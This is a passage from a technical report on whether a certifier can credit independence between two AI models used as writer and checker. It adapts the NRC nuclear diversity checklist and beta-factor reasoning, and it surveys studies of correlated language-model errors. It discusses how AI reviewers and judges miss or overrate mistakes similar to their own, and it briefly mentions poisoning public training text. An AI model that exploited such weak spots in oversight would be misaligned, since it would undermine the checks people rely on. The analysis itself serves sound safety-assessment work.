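3. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next. If an assessor already knows how often A fails, learning that A has failed on a particular demand says nothing about whether B is perfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

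The result is an upper limit:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

For example, if A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. The calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so hard demands do not undermine it, and the real failure rate is probably lower.

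Under this argument, the hard part is estimating the two numbers. Testing can provide a figure for A, but assessors have to judge the probability that B is imperfect from its simplicity, mathematical proof and thorough testing. Their doubts about the two channels may also be connected, because if engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, both channels may be wrong even if they match their specifications.

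Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can account for this with one more number, C, the probability that such a problem defeats both channels:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The assessor now estimates P(A fails) and P(B is imperfect) assuming there is no such problem. If C is 1 in 100,000, the limit in the example doubles to about two failures in 100,000 demands. If C is 1 in 1,000, the limit is slightly more than one in 1,000 and the second channel adds nothing to what the assessor can claim, so the requirements are still critical.

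A monitor that acts when it shouldn't can also be dangerous, for example by disconnecting healthy flight controls. Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to such failures. A good main channel does not protect against them, so the monitor itself must very rarely act by mistake.

This approach works best for channels like the small proof checker in the Kind 2 study, or a device simple enough to meet the NRC's conditions for exhaustive testing. It doesn't help with two large, complex programs, because nobody would believe either is free of faults.

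### Why regulators might still require diversity

Diversity can be worth having even if failures are not independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, when one program of an average pair failed, the other failed on the same case about 2 per cent of the time. That resembles a beta factor of 2 per cent, which is within the range IEC 61508 allows for hardware. An engineer who assumed that figure would have claimed roughly the right benefit, while one who assumed independence would have underestimated how often both programs fail together by a factor of 36. However, nobody could have known the right figure before running the million tests.

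The failure rates that aircraft require are too low to measure. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at these rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it as given. Knight and Leveson accept that diverse programs may improve reliability, but they also object to relying on them to prove extremely low failure rates. They add that hardly any experiments on diversity compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal proof, a comparison that a designer with a limited budget would need.

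Bishop makes a more practical argument for diverse programs. A developer can't show that a program is free of faults, but using two programs gives protection as long as their faults affect different inputs, which is easier to achieve. He adds that diversity gives the most confidence when good development has already made faults rare, so it can't replace careful work. He thinks it may be better to build diversity into the whole plant, with channels that perform different functions.

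In 1997 a panel of the US National Research Council considered this evidence in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. It recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continue to treat common-cause software failure as credible and keep its basic requirement for diversity. The panel thought that channels with different functions could be effective, but doubted that different programming languages, design teams or suppliers would achieve much if the channels performed the same function. It noted that such differences do not establish whether failures are independent.

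The panel found no generally effective way to evaluate the diversity of two programs that perform the same function, and advised the NRC against funding research to find one. The agency later commissioned the Oak Ridge scoring method despite that advice.

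## What would a diversity checklist for two AI models contain?

A certifier could adapt the NRC's checklist to AI fairly easily, because each of its seven diversity attributes has a rough counterpart in how developers build and run the models. But the adapted checklist would award points for different chips, which should have little effect on a model's mistakes, and no points for different training data, which probably has a large effect. With the NRC's published weights, two language models from different companies score 0.69 against a pass mark of 1, or 1.07 if the assessor makes two generous judgements. A language model paired with a formal proof checker, which is a much more independent check, scores 1.08.

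A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers train it rather than writing rules for each thing it should say. They first adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts large amounts of text well, and then train it further on examples and feedback.

### Several versions of a model

Researchers have mostly applied N-version programming to machine learning, not the checklists. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) proposed it for applications such as self-driving cars, because a machine-learning model's output is very sensitive to its input. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) introduces reliability metrics for systems that locate objects in images. A suggested next step is to search for the combinations of models and input images that do best on those metrics. Choosing the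 images as well as the models resembles signal diversity.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) describes two ways to produce versions for a voter to compare. Developers could build different kinds of system for the same task, such as a neural network and a set of written rules. They could also train one kind of network several times, on different subsets of the data or from different starting values. The NRC would recognise the first as design diversity, but it has no criterion for the second.

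Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents writing the programs in place of the students. They varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language, but the programs did not fail independently. Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model ancestry among the things that could still make the programs alike.

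*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, defines a measure called redundancy effectiveness. It is the gain a group of voting programs achieves, as a share of the gain expected if they failed independently. For example, suppose a single program solves 80 per cent of problems, and three programs should solve 90 per cent if they fail independently. If the three solve 84 per cent, their redundancy effectiveness is 40 per cent.

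These methods can show how well a set of versions works after someone has built and tested it. A certifier who wants to give credit beforehand needs a list of differences, as in the nuclear scheme.

### Translating the seven attributes

The table below is an illustration, not part of any published scheme. It lists the leading criteria for each attribute and the closest equivalent for AI models.

| Attribute | Industrial criterion | Nearest counterpart for AI models | How an assessor could verify it |
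|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | A neural network and a theorem prover or rule-based checker | Inspect the second channel |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different designs | Different developers, each training its own model from scratch | Check training records for a shared starting model |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processor architectures | Different chips and training software | Ask for hosting and training records |
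| Function | Different mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Producing an answer and checking it by another method | Read each channel's instructions and logs |
| Life-cycle | Different companies, designers and testers | Different research teams, contractors and annotators (people who write or rate training examples) | Check contracts and staff lists, including subcontractors' |
| Signal | Different measured quantities | Different documents, searches or test results while the models are running | Check logs of what each model received |
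| Logic | Different algorithms, timing, operating systems and languages | Different training objectives, ways of generating text and software for running the model | Read the developers' technical documents, if they provide them |

The assessor can verify design, function and signal diversity most easily, because whoever sets up the pair decides what the second channel is, what it does and what evidence it receives. For the other attributes, the assessor mostly depends on what the developers disclose.

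According to the NRC's 2010 diversity report, most diversity attributes are meant to affect how people develop a system, what the finished system contains or how it behaves when it runs. Only function and signal diversity are also meant to affect the system's purpose, so they can help if the requirements are wrong. A second language model that receives the same request and documents as the first adds little function or signal diversity.

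An assessor would also have to decide what counts as a channel. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest comparing the whole configuration of AI agents, including instructions, memory, tools and interaction history, not just the model. This is similar to Preckshot's blocks, since two agents that use the same search tool could both fail because of one bad result.

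### Scoring two language models

Suppose one company's language model writes a program and another company's model reviews it. Companies often keep details of their commercial models' chips, network structure and training methods private, so the judgements below are assumptions about a typical pair. The points are the NRC's criterion weights multiplied by its attribute weights and by 100.

- Design: Both channels are neural networks of the same general type, so they get no credit for different technologies or approaches. Two companies probably arrange their networks somewhat differently, which earns the lowest criterion.
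- Equipment manufacturer: Different companies make the same basic kind of product. This earns 5 points instead of the 10 for fundamentally different designs.
- Logic processing equipment: The models run on chips with different architectures, circuit boards and connections.
- Function: One model writes and the other reviews, which counts as a different purpose. Both work by generating text, so the mechanism is the same. Both act once on each program, so the pair gets no credit for different response times.
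- Life-cycle: The companies, developers and testers are all different. The criterion for separate management teams applies only within one company.
- Signal: Both models work from the same request and the same program, so the pair gets nothing.
- Logic: The spreadsheet automatically credits different algorithms when the channels have different functions. The pair also gets credit for different software to run the models and different ways of splitting text into pieces. Both models generate text one piece after another, so the pair gets no credit for timing.

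In the second pair, the same language model writes the program and a formal proof that it meets a mathematical specification. A small proof checker, developed by other people, then verifies each step. The assessor ticks different technologies, different mechanisms and different purposes, but not different response times. The spreadsheet fills in 12 more criteria, which all seem fair because the checker is an ordinary program that runs on an ordinary processor. This pair gets no signal credit either, because the checker works from the same specification as the model.

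| Attribute | Two language models | Language model and proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Function | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Life-cycle | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Signal | 0 | 0 |
| Logic | 51.3 | 73.3 |
| Total | 186 | 293 |
| Total divided by 271 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

The ranking is sensible, and the language models fail, as a cautious certifier would probably want. But the reasons for the scores are less reassuring.

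Almost a quarter of the language models' points come from their chips. Different chips might protect against a hardware fault, but a model's answers depend mainly on its parameters, so the same model should give nearly the same answers on another company's chips. Another 49 points come from telling one model to write and the other to review. In a reactor, different functions involve different physics and calculations, but a user can change a language model's function by changing a sentence in its instructions.

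A single model can therefore earn much of this credit by reviewing its own work. A second copy of the model that runs on different chips with different software, and is instructed to review, would score 109 points. A careful assessor would remove the 29 points for different algorithms, because both copies are the same network. The reviewer would still score 80 points with exactly the same parameters as the writer.

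Before that correction, the two-company pair scores 77 points more than the self-reviewing model. Of these, 53 come from using different companies and different people, and most of the rest come from how the companies arrange their networks. The two companies may still have trained their models on much of the same public text, hired the same annotation contractors and used similar training methods. If so, the pair gets credit for separate organisations even though the models share most of what shaped their behaviour.

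### Two generous judgements

A developer who wants the language models to pass could improve the pair in two ways. The first is to let the reviewer run the program and see the test results, if the writer can't. An assessor could treat the results as a different kind of evidence and award 43 points for signal diversity, which would raise the score to 229 points, or 0.85. Access to the test results is a real improvement because the tests can expose mistakes that both models would overlook in the code.

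The second is to use a different kind of language model as the reviewer, such as a diffusion model. Diffusion models refine a whole passage in several rounds, while most language models write from beginning to end. An assessor might accept this as a different approach within the same technology. The spreadsheet would then add credit for timing and for fundamentally different products, raising the score to 290 points, or 1.07.

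The pair now passes and is only three points behind the model with the proof checker. But the diffusion model may have learned from the same text as the writer, and so may rate the same faulty code as normal. The score would be 290 whether the two models shared all of their training data or none of it.

A stricter assessor could credit only what can be established from the company names and assigned tasks. The original pair would then lose its points for network structure, chips, software and text splitting, and would score 102 points, or 0.38. The result for the same two companies therefore ranges from 0.38 to 1.07, depending on how the models are set up, what the assessor believes about them and how generously the assessor reads the criteria.

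Two language models from different companies most resemble the NRC's strategy C, which an applicant can match instead of reaching the pass mark. But strategy C also requires functional and signal diversity, so this route would not help two models that read the same material and work in the same way.

### A list of what models can share

The closest published counterpart to the NRC's attributes may be a table in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and attack software. The table lists what two models can have in common, rather than how they differ. The third column below is an added comparison with the NRC's scheme.

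| What two models can share | Suggested tests | Closest NRC attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers disclose the overlap, or testers plant marked text in public sources | None |
| Ancestry, such as a common base model or teacher | Compare the models' failures on problems with known flaws | Equipment manufacturer, in part |
| Training procedure and developer | Compare failures across developers, and hide who wrote the work under review | Life-cycle and logic |
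| Agent software, instructions and search sources | Audit the configuration and plant harmless test instructions | Logic processing equipment and logic |
| Method of checking | Work out which kinds of flaw each tool covers | Design and function |
| What the check compares the work with | The person responsible for the requirement reviews the specification | Function and signal, in part |

In Ghanem's view, using a different vendor addresses the training procedure but only part of the ancestry. Vendors typically share training data. This view usefully corrects the NRC-style score, which gives credit under two attributes for using a different company.

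Ghanem traces the problem to older rules written for people. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, requires a reviewer to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, in which case they would follow the standard but share the model's blind spots.

The paper applies Littlewood and Miller's model of software versions to a writer and a reviewer. If the reviewer tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them, more flaws escape than if the two failed independently. Ghanem argues that a shared training history makes this more likely. A model that has learned to write a certain kind of faulty code also treats that code as normal, so a similar model is less likely to notice the fault.

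An assessor can test this by comparing how often the reviewer misses flaws that the writing model made with how often it misses flaws that testers planted independently. If it misses 30 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, the pair misses three times as many flaws as it would if the two models failed independently. Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio, and it is much like Bishop's dependency factor D.

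Ghanem gives no weights or pass mark, so this table can't replace the NRC's score. Ghanem mainly argues about where correlation comes from, and acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models from a shared background fail together across writing, defending and attacking software.

### Where the translation breaks

The NRC's attributes describe systems that engineers design to a specification. Aviation authorities can look for different sets of requirements when assessing whether two channels are functionally independent. A language model has no written requirements for most of its behaviour. Its developer may publish general principles, but training determines how it responds to a particular piece of code. An assessor therefore can't compare two models' requirements, or trace a shared mistake to a sentence that both teams misread.

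A proof checker avoids this problem for its own work because its task is exactly defined, but someone still has to write the specification. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the boot code.

Suppose a user asks for a program that lets managers see their own staff's salaries, and the model takes this to mean all salaries. If the model also writes the formal specification, it can produce a program that reveals everyone's salary, along with a valid proof that the program meets the specification, which the checker will accept. If an independent engineer writes the specification, the checker will probably expose the mistake. The pair scores 1.08 in both cases, because the NRC's scheme has no criterion for who wrote the requirement.

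The scheme doesn't cover training data either. The closest equivalent for conventional software is the programmers' education, which the life-cycle attribute covers only indirectly, by requiring different people. Training data affects a language model's behaviour more directly. It is also a possible route for an attack, whereas the nuclear scheme mainly addresses accidental faults. Ghanem warns that anyone who plants harmful examples in public text could affect every model that trains on it.

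Shared ancestry creates a similar problem. If a company adapts another company's model and sells it under a new name, the adapted model resembles the relabelled circuit boards that Preckshot warned about. An assessor could detect this by comparing the models' parameters, if both companies provided them.

A developer can also train a new model on the answers of an older one, a method called distillation. The new model may have a different structure, run on different chips and come from a different company, so it can score well on the checklist even if it has learned some of the older model's mistakes. Comparing the models' parameters might not reveal the connection. The developer might not know about it either, since public text now includes a lot of writing by language models.

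An assessor could ask developers to disclose all this, but would have trouble checking the answers. Development records support claims of independence between two aviation tools. Equivalent records for language models would have to cover the training text, human feedback and any use of other models' outputs, and could be enormous and commercially sensitive.

Tieman and Markou do without such records by comparing the text that models produce. They compress two models' answers separately and together, then measure how much space compressing them together saves. A large saving suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. The comparison works without the developers' cooperation, but it doesn't show which training data or methods the models share.

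Any result would also apply only to the versions the assessor examined. Nuclear operators rarely replace a protection system, but AI developers release new models often, and Ghanem recommends measuring independence again after each update. A reviewer could lose much of its independence in one update if its developer started training it on the other model's outputs.

Adding rows for training data and ancestry would fix the most obvious gaps, but nobody knows how many points they should be worth. The survey behind the NRC's attribute weights contains no evidence about language models, and there is no comparable record of model pairs that regulators have accepted or that have failed together in service.

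The missing weight for training data could decide the result. Suppose an assessor added training data as an eighth attribute with a weight of 1.000, the same as design. Entirely different data would raise the original pair's score by 100 points, from 186 to 286, just above the pass mark. With the same data, the pair would stay at 186 and fail. The pass mark would also need to change, because it is the average score of 15 designs that had no training data.

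## Do the items on such a checklist predict whether AI models fail together?

The items predict shared failures only weakly. Two language models from different companies, with different architectures (the basic design of the neural network), share fewer mistakes than two closely related models, but far more than independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two unrelated models of average accuracy were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Its regression implies about 54 per cent for models that share a developer and an architecture. The models' accuracy, which is not among the NRC's attributes, can matter more than either developer or architecture.

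### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. If a question has four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time.

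Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a chance-corrected measure, κp, which covers all the questions:

κp = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives each option, so two models that are almost undecided between the same options count as similar even if their final choices differ. The chance agreement is what would be expected from two models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared, if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

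Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 36 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5 per cent, for an expected agreement of 41 per cent. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, κp is 0.32. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Both methods assume that a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If one wrong option looks right to almost everyone, models will agree on it even if their developers have nothing in common. The models still fail together, but choosing a different supplier would not help.

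Multiple-choice tests can also produce agreement that would not occur elsewhere. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Two models that both favour C will often give the same wrong answer without sharing a misconception.

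### A different developer

Kim and colleagues also studied questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They compared these ratings with human ratings and measured how closely the models' errors correlated.

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
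| What the figures below measure | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Correlation between rating errors |
| Expected if the models are unrelated | 0.127 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Average accuracy, nothing listed in common | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if the company is the same | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (may be due to chance) |
| Added if the architecture is the same | 0.076 | No data | No data |
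| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.086 |

On HELM, choosing a model from another company reduces the share of wrong answers that match from about 62 per cent to 60 per cent. The listed features explain between 34 and 61 per cent of the variation between pairs of models. These features include accuracy, so company and architecture explain less.

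Some pairs of models with different company names are almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related. An assessor who checked only the suppliers' names would give this pair full credit.

A newer study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found no measurable benefit from mixing model families. About 15 small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model, so using a second model helped a little. But models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. At a correlation of 0.59, 30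 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

| Pair | Error correlation |
|---|---|
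| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

Some of the models may have learned the outcomes during training, so Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation only rose from 0.77 to 0.78.

These correlations are hard to interpret because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose two forecasters know nothing and pick unrelated numbers around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the outcomes are "yes", their errors will correlate at 0.86. The résumé figures may have a similar problem, because the researchers compared every model with the same human rating.

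Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this comparison is useful only if the studies of humans calculated errors the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

Some pairs from different developers are more independent. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculation problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash often succeeded and failed on different problems from the others, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of them. A small study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), was inconclusive for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, but the GPT and Claude models did not give the same wrong answer significantly more often than expected by chance.

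### A different architecture

Most language models are transformers, which predict the next word by referring back to all the earlier text. Mamba models instead keep a running summary of the earlier text. In the NRC's terms, these are arguably different approaches within one technology.

Goel and colleagues tested whether the difference matters, using two Falcon3 models of about seven billion parameters each, one a Mamba model and the other a transformer. They compared both with transformers of similar size and accuracy from two other developers. The table gives κp for the models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

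| Pair | What differs | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Architecture | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | Developer | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | Developer | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | Both | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | Both | 0.011 | 0.058 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning, and that using a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make models diverse. Before tuning, the two Falcon models were more alike than any pair from different developers, which supports this conclusion.

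The figures after tuning are less clear. The Falcon transformer was then more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba model from its own family. Using Mamba instead of the transformer also reduced κp by 55 to 63 per cent in all four comparisons with an outside model. The change in architecture therefore seems to have reduced similarity, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of Falcon models, and the differences may depend on how the developer trained each one.

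Instruction tuning had the most consistent effect, making all five pairs more similar and multiplying κp by about two to seven. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar instructions. An NRC-style score, which ignores training data, would not reflect this.

Architecture is harder to separate from ancestry in the larger study by Kim and colleagues, because many models on a public leaderboard are presumably adaptations of others. Models with the same architecture may therefore also have started from the same parameters.

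### A different size or capability

Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size make more of the same mistakes, and that accurate models do so even if their developers and architectures differ. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time when both are wrong. Their higher accuracy raises this rate six times as much as sharing a company does.

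Goel and colleagues found the same trend with κp: more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, using the question sets MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models.

One likely reason is that better models now fail mainly on hard questions, much as more testing of software removes only the faults that are easy to find. But Goel and colleagues found that average similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on others, so difficulty does not seem to explain the whole trend.

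Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 per cent of questions. A very good model will answer these correctly and be marked wrong. If its measured error rate is 5 per cent, 40 per cent of its "errors" are mistakes in the key, and another very good model will be marked wrong on the same questions. The Fermi study flagged 5.5 per cent of its questions as possible key errors, but removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly.

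A certifier might therefore want to pair models of different capability. On HELM, if one model is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the regression predicts that their wrong answers will match 58 per cent of the time instead of 74 per cent. But the weaker model will be wrong more often, so the pair may be more independent without being more reliable.

Weaker models can make a group worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote among them was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared mistakes limited the benefit of voting, but so did giving the weakest model as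 much influence as the best.

### When one model marks another's answers

Most of these studies compare models that answer the same questions. Two also tested having one model check another's answers, which a certifier would care about more.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether the answers of up to 39 others were right, without giving them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and κp. After the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per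 cent right against 41 per cent.

Kim and colleagues calculated what would happen if a judge accepted only answers that matched its own. It would overrate models less accurate than itself, because it would accept the mistakes they shared. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company, so using a judge from a different company helps. But judges also overrated less accurate models from other companies.

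### Different programming languages and instructions

The experiments on AI-written programs vary more of the items on the NRC's list. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers twelve models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three ways of wording the request. Nogueira and colleagues compared how often two programs failed the same test with how often they would if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. They analysed ordinary and unusual inputs separately, so that a few hard tests would not account for all the overlap.

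Programs from different models failed on the same tests less often than programs from one model, but still much more often than independent programs would. Voting among three or five programs gave 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement that independent programs would give, and less than 30 per cent if one model wrote them all. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the request, which agrees with Preckshot's ranking of programming language last among his software criteria.

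In the clearest case where mixing models helps, five programs voting together solved 91 per cent of problems, a modest gain over the 88 per cent solved by the average single program.

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI agents, which wrote 48 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Some pairs shared many failures even though different agents had written them in different languages. Most of the mistakes came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using different agents or languages would not remove those difficulties.

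Voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average single program to 131 for the average group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 per cent had no failures. The threefold average gain is much smaller than the 19-fold gain in the original experiment, presumably because some groups contained two programs with the same fault.

### Comparing what models write

If the labels are weak predictors, an assessor could compare the models' behaviour directly. Tieman and Markou tested whether the way models write can predict which pairs will make the same mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and used a text compressor to compare them. If C is the size of a text after compression, the distance between answers x and y is:

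distance = (C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers compress to 800 bytes each and to 1,300 bytes together, the distance between them is (1,300 − 800)/800, or 0.63. The distance would be near 0 for identical answers, because the compressor could reuse almost everything from the first, and near 1 for answers with no patterns in common.

The distance also depends on which characters the models use, such as how much punctuation they add. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions predicted. Shuffling destroys the order of the bytes but keeps the same characters, so the remainder reflects how the models arrange their text. Pairs with a larger uncorrected distance shared slightly more mistakes, but pairs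 with a larger corrected distance shared fewer.

The next step was to test all 703 pairs on ten separate benchmarks, including mathematics, science and reasoning questions. Each model attempted each question five times. For each pair, Tieman and Markou compared every attempt by one model with every attempt by the other and calculated:

shared wrong answers = comparisons in which both give the same wrong answer / comparisons in which at least one is wrong

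For example, suppose one model answers C three times and correctly twice, and the other answers C twice, D once and correctly twice. Of the 25 comparisons, six match on C and four have both models right, so the result is 6/(25 − 4), or 0.29.

They then corrected this figure for chance, using the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to a question. Unlike κp, this correction accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

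Pairs of models with a larger compression distance tended to share fewer mistakes. The partial rank correlation between distance and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Distance therefore explains roughly 5 per cent of the remaining variation in the rankings. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

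When the pairs were grouped into bands by distance, the chance-corrected figure fell 48 per cent, from 0.167 in the band with the smallest distances to 0.086 in the band with the largest, which is still above zero. When they were grouped by difference in meaning, the figure barely changed (0.141 and 0.139). These are averages over many pairs, and the correlation is weak, so an individual distant pair could still share many mistakes.

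Tieman and Markou regard provider and architecture labels as weak proxies for independence. In one example, they compare two pairs of models from different companies, Granite with Hermes and GPT-5.6 with Grok. The uncorrected distances are nearly equal, at 0.675 and 0.678. After the correction, the Granite and Hermes models are closer than expected and the GPT and Grok models are further apart, a difference that the label "different developer" does not capture.

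But the study's main analysis doesn't control for developer or architecture, so it can't show how much the compression distance adds beyond those labels. Models from one company may write alike. The study also finds only an association, and it leaves open whether choosing more distant models would make a group more reliable.

### How close these measures come to a beta factor

None of these figures can replace the beta factor in a reliability calculation, because beta is a fraction of one channel's failures and most of the AI measures have a different denominator.

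Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. They are both wrong on 10 per cent of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 per cent.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| κp (Goel and colleagues) | (0.76 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) | 0.31 |
| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 6/20 | 0.30 |
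| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou) | 6/30 | 0.20 |

The beta for this pair depends on what counts as a joint failure. If both models only have to be wrong, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, beta is about 0.44. If they have to give the same wrong answer, which comparing the two answers would not catch, beta is about 0.26. This second value assumes that a shared cause always produces the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou's figure of 0.20, before the correction for chance, is fairly close to it. Their figure is lower mainly because it divides by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong, rather than by the number of errors one model makes.

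If two models are equally accurate and the uncorrected figure is c, one model repeats a share of the other's errors between c and 2c/(1 + c). Tieman and Markou give four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with c ranging from 0.021 to 0.465. If the models in each pair were equally accurate, one would repeat 2 to 4 per cent of the other's errors in the least similar pair and 47 to 63 per cent in the most similar. The lowest of these figures would fall within the range that IEC 61508 allows for hardware, while the highest is far above it.

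Several differences would remain after this conversion. The repeated errors include coincidences, which the beta-factor model counts separately and which are common when AI models get many questions wrong. Researchers also choose difficult benchmark questions, so the results may not match the mix of easy and hard work that the AI models would do in use.

The chance-corrected figure also counts a wrong answer that nearly every model gives as partly coincidence, because it estimates chance from the other models. If all 38 models had learned the same mistake from the same website, the correction would hide much of their resemblance, although a checker from that group would probably miss the mistake every time. A beta factor would have to count the shared mistake in full.

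## How could independence between AI models be credited before deployment?

A certifier could test how many of one AI model's mistakes a second model misses, on tasks like those the pair will do, and then give less credit for independence than the result suggests. The items on an NRC-style checklist predict shared mistakes too weakly to justify credit, but they could help the certifier reject pairs with a known common origin. The certifier could also rely on a checker that isn't an AI model, or ask the developer to show that the consequences would be tolerable if both models failed. All these measures have precedents in industrial safety, and European aviation guidance already calls for a version of the test.

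### What aviation guidance on AI allows

In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA explains what it expects from applicants who want to use machine learning in aviation. This is a concept paper and not a rule, though EASA can refer to it when it assesses a project. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not yet large language models. Three of its provisions affect redundant or diverse models:

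- EASA will at first accept only machine-learning constituents (the parts of a system that contain a trained model) with no items at level A or B.
- Applicants may not reduce the assurance level of items inside a constituent.
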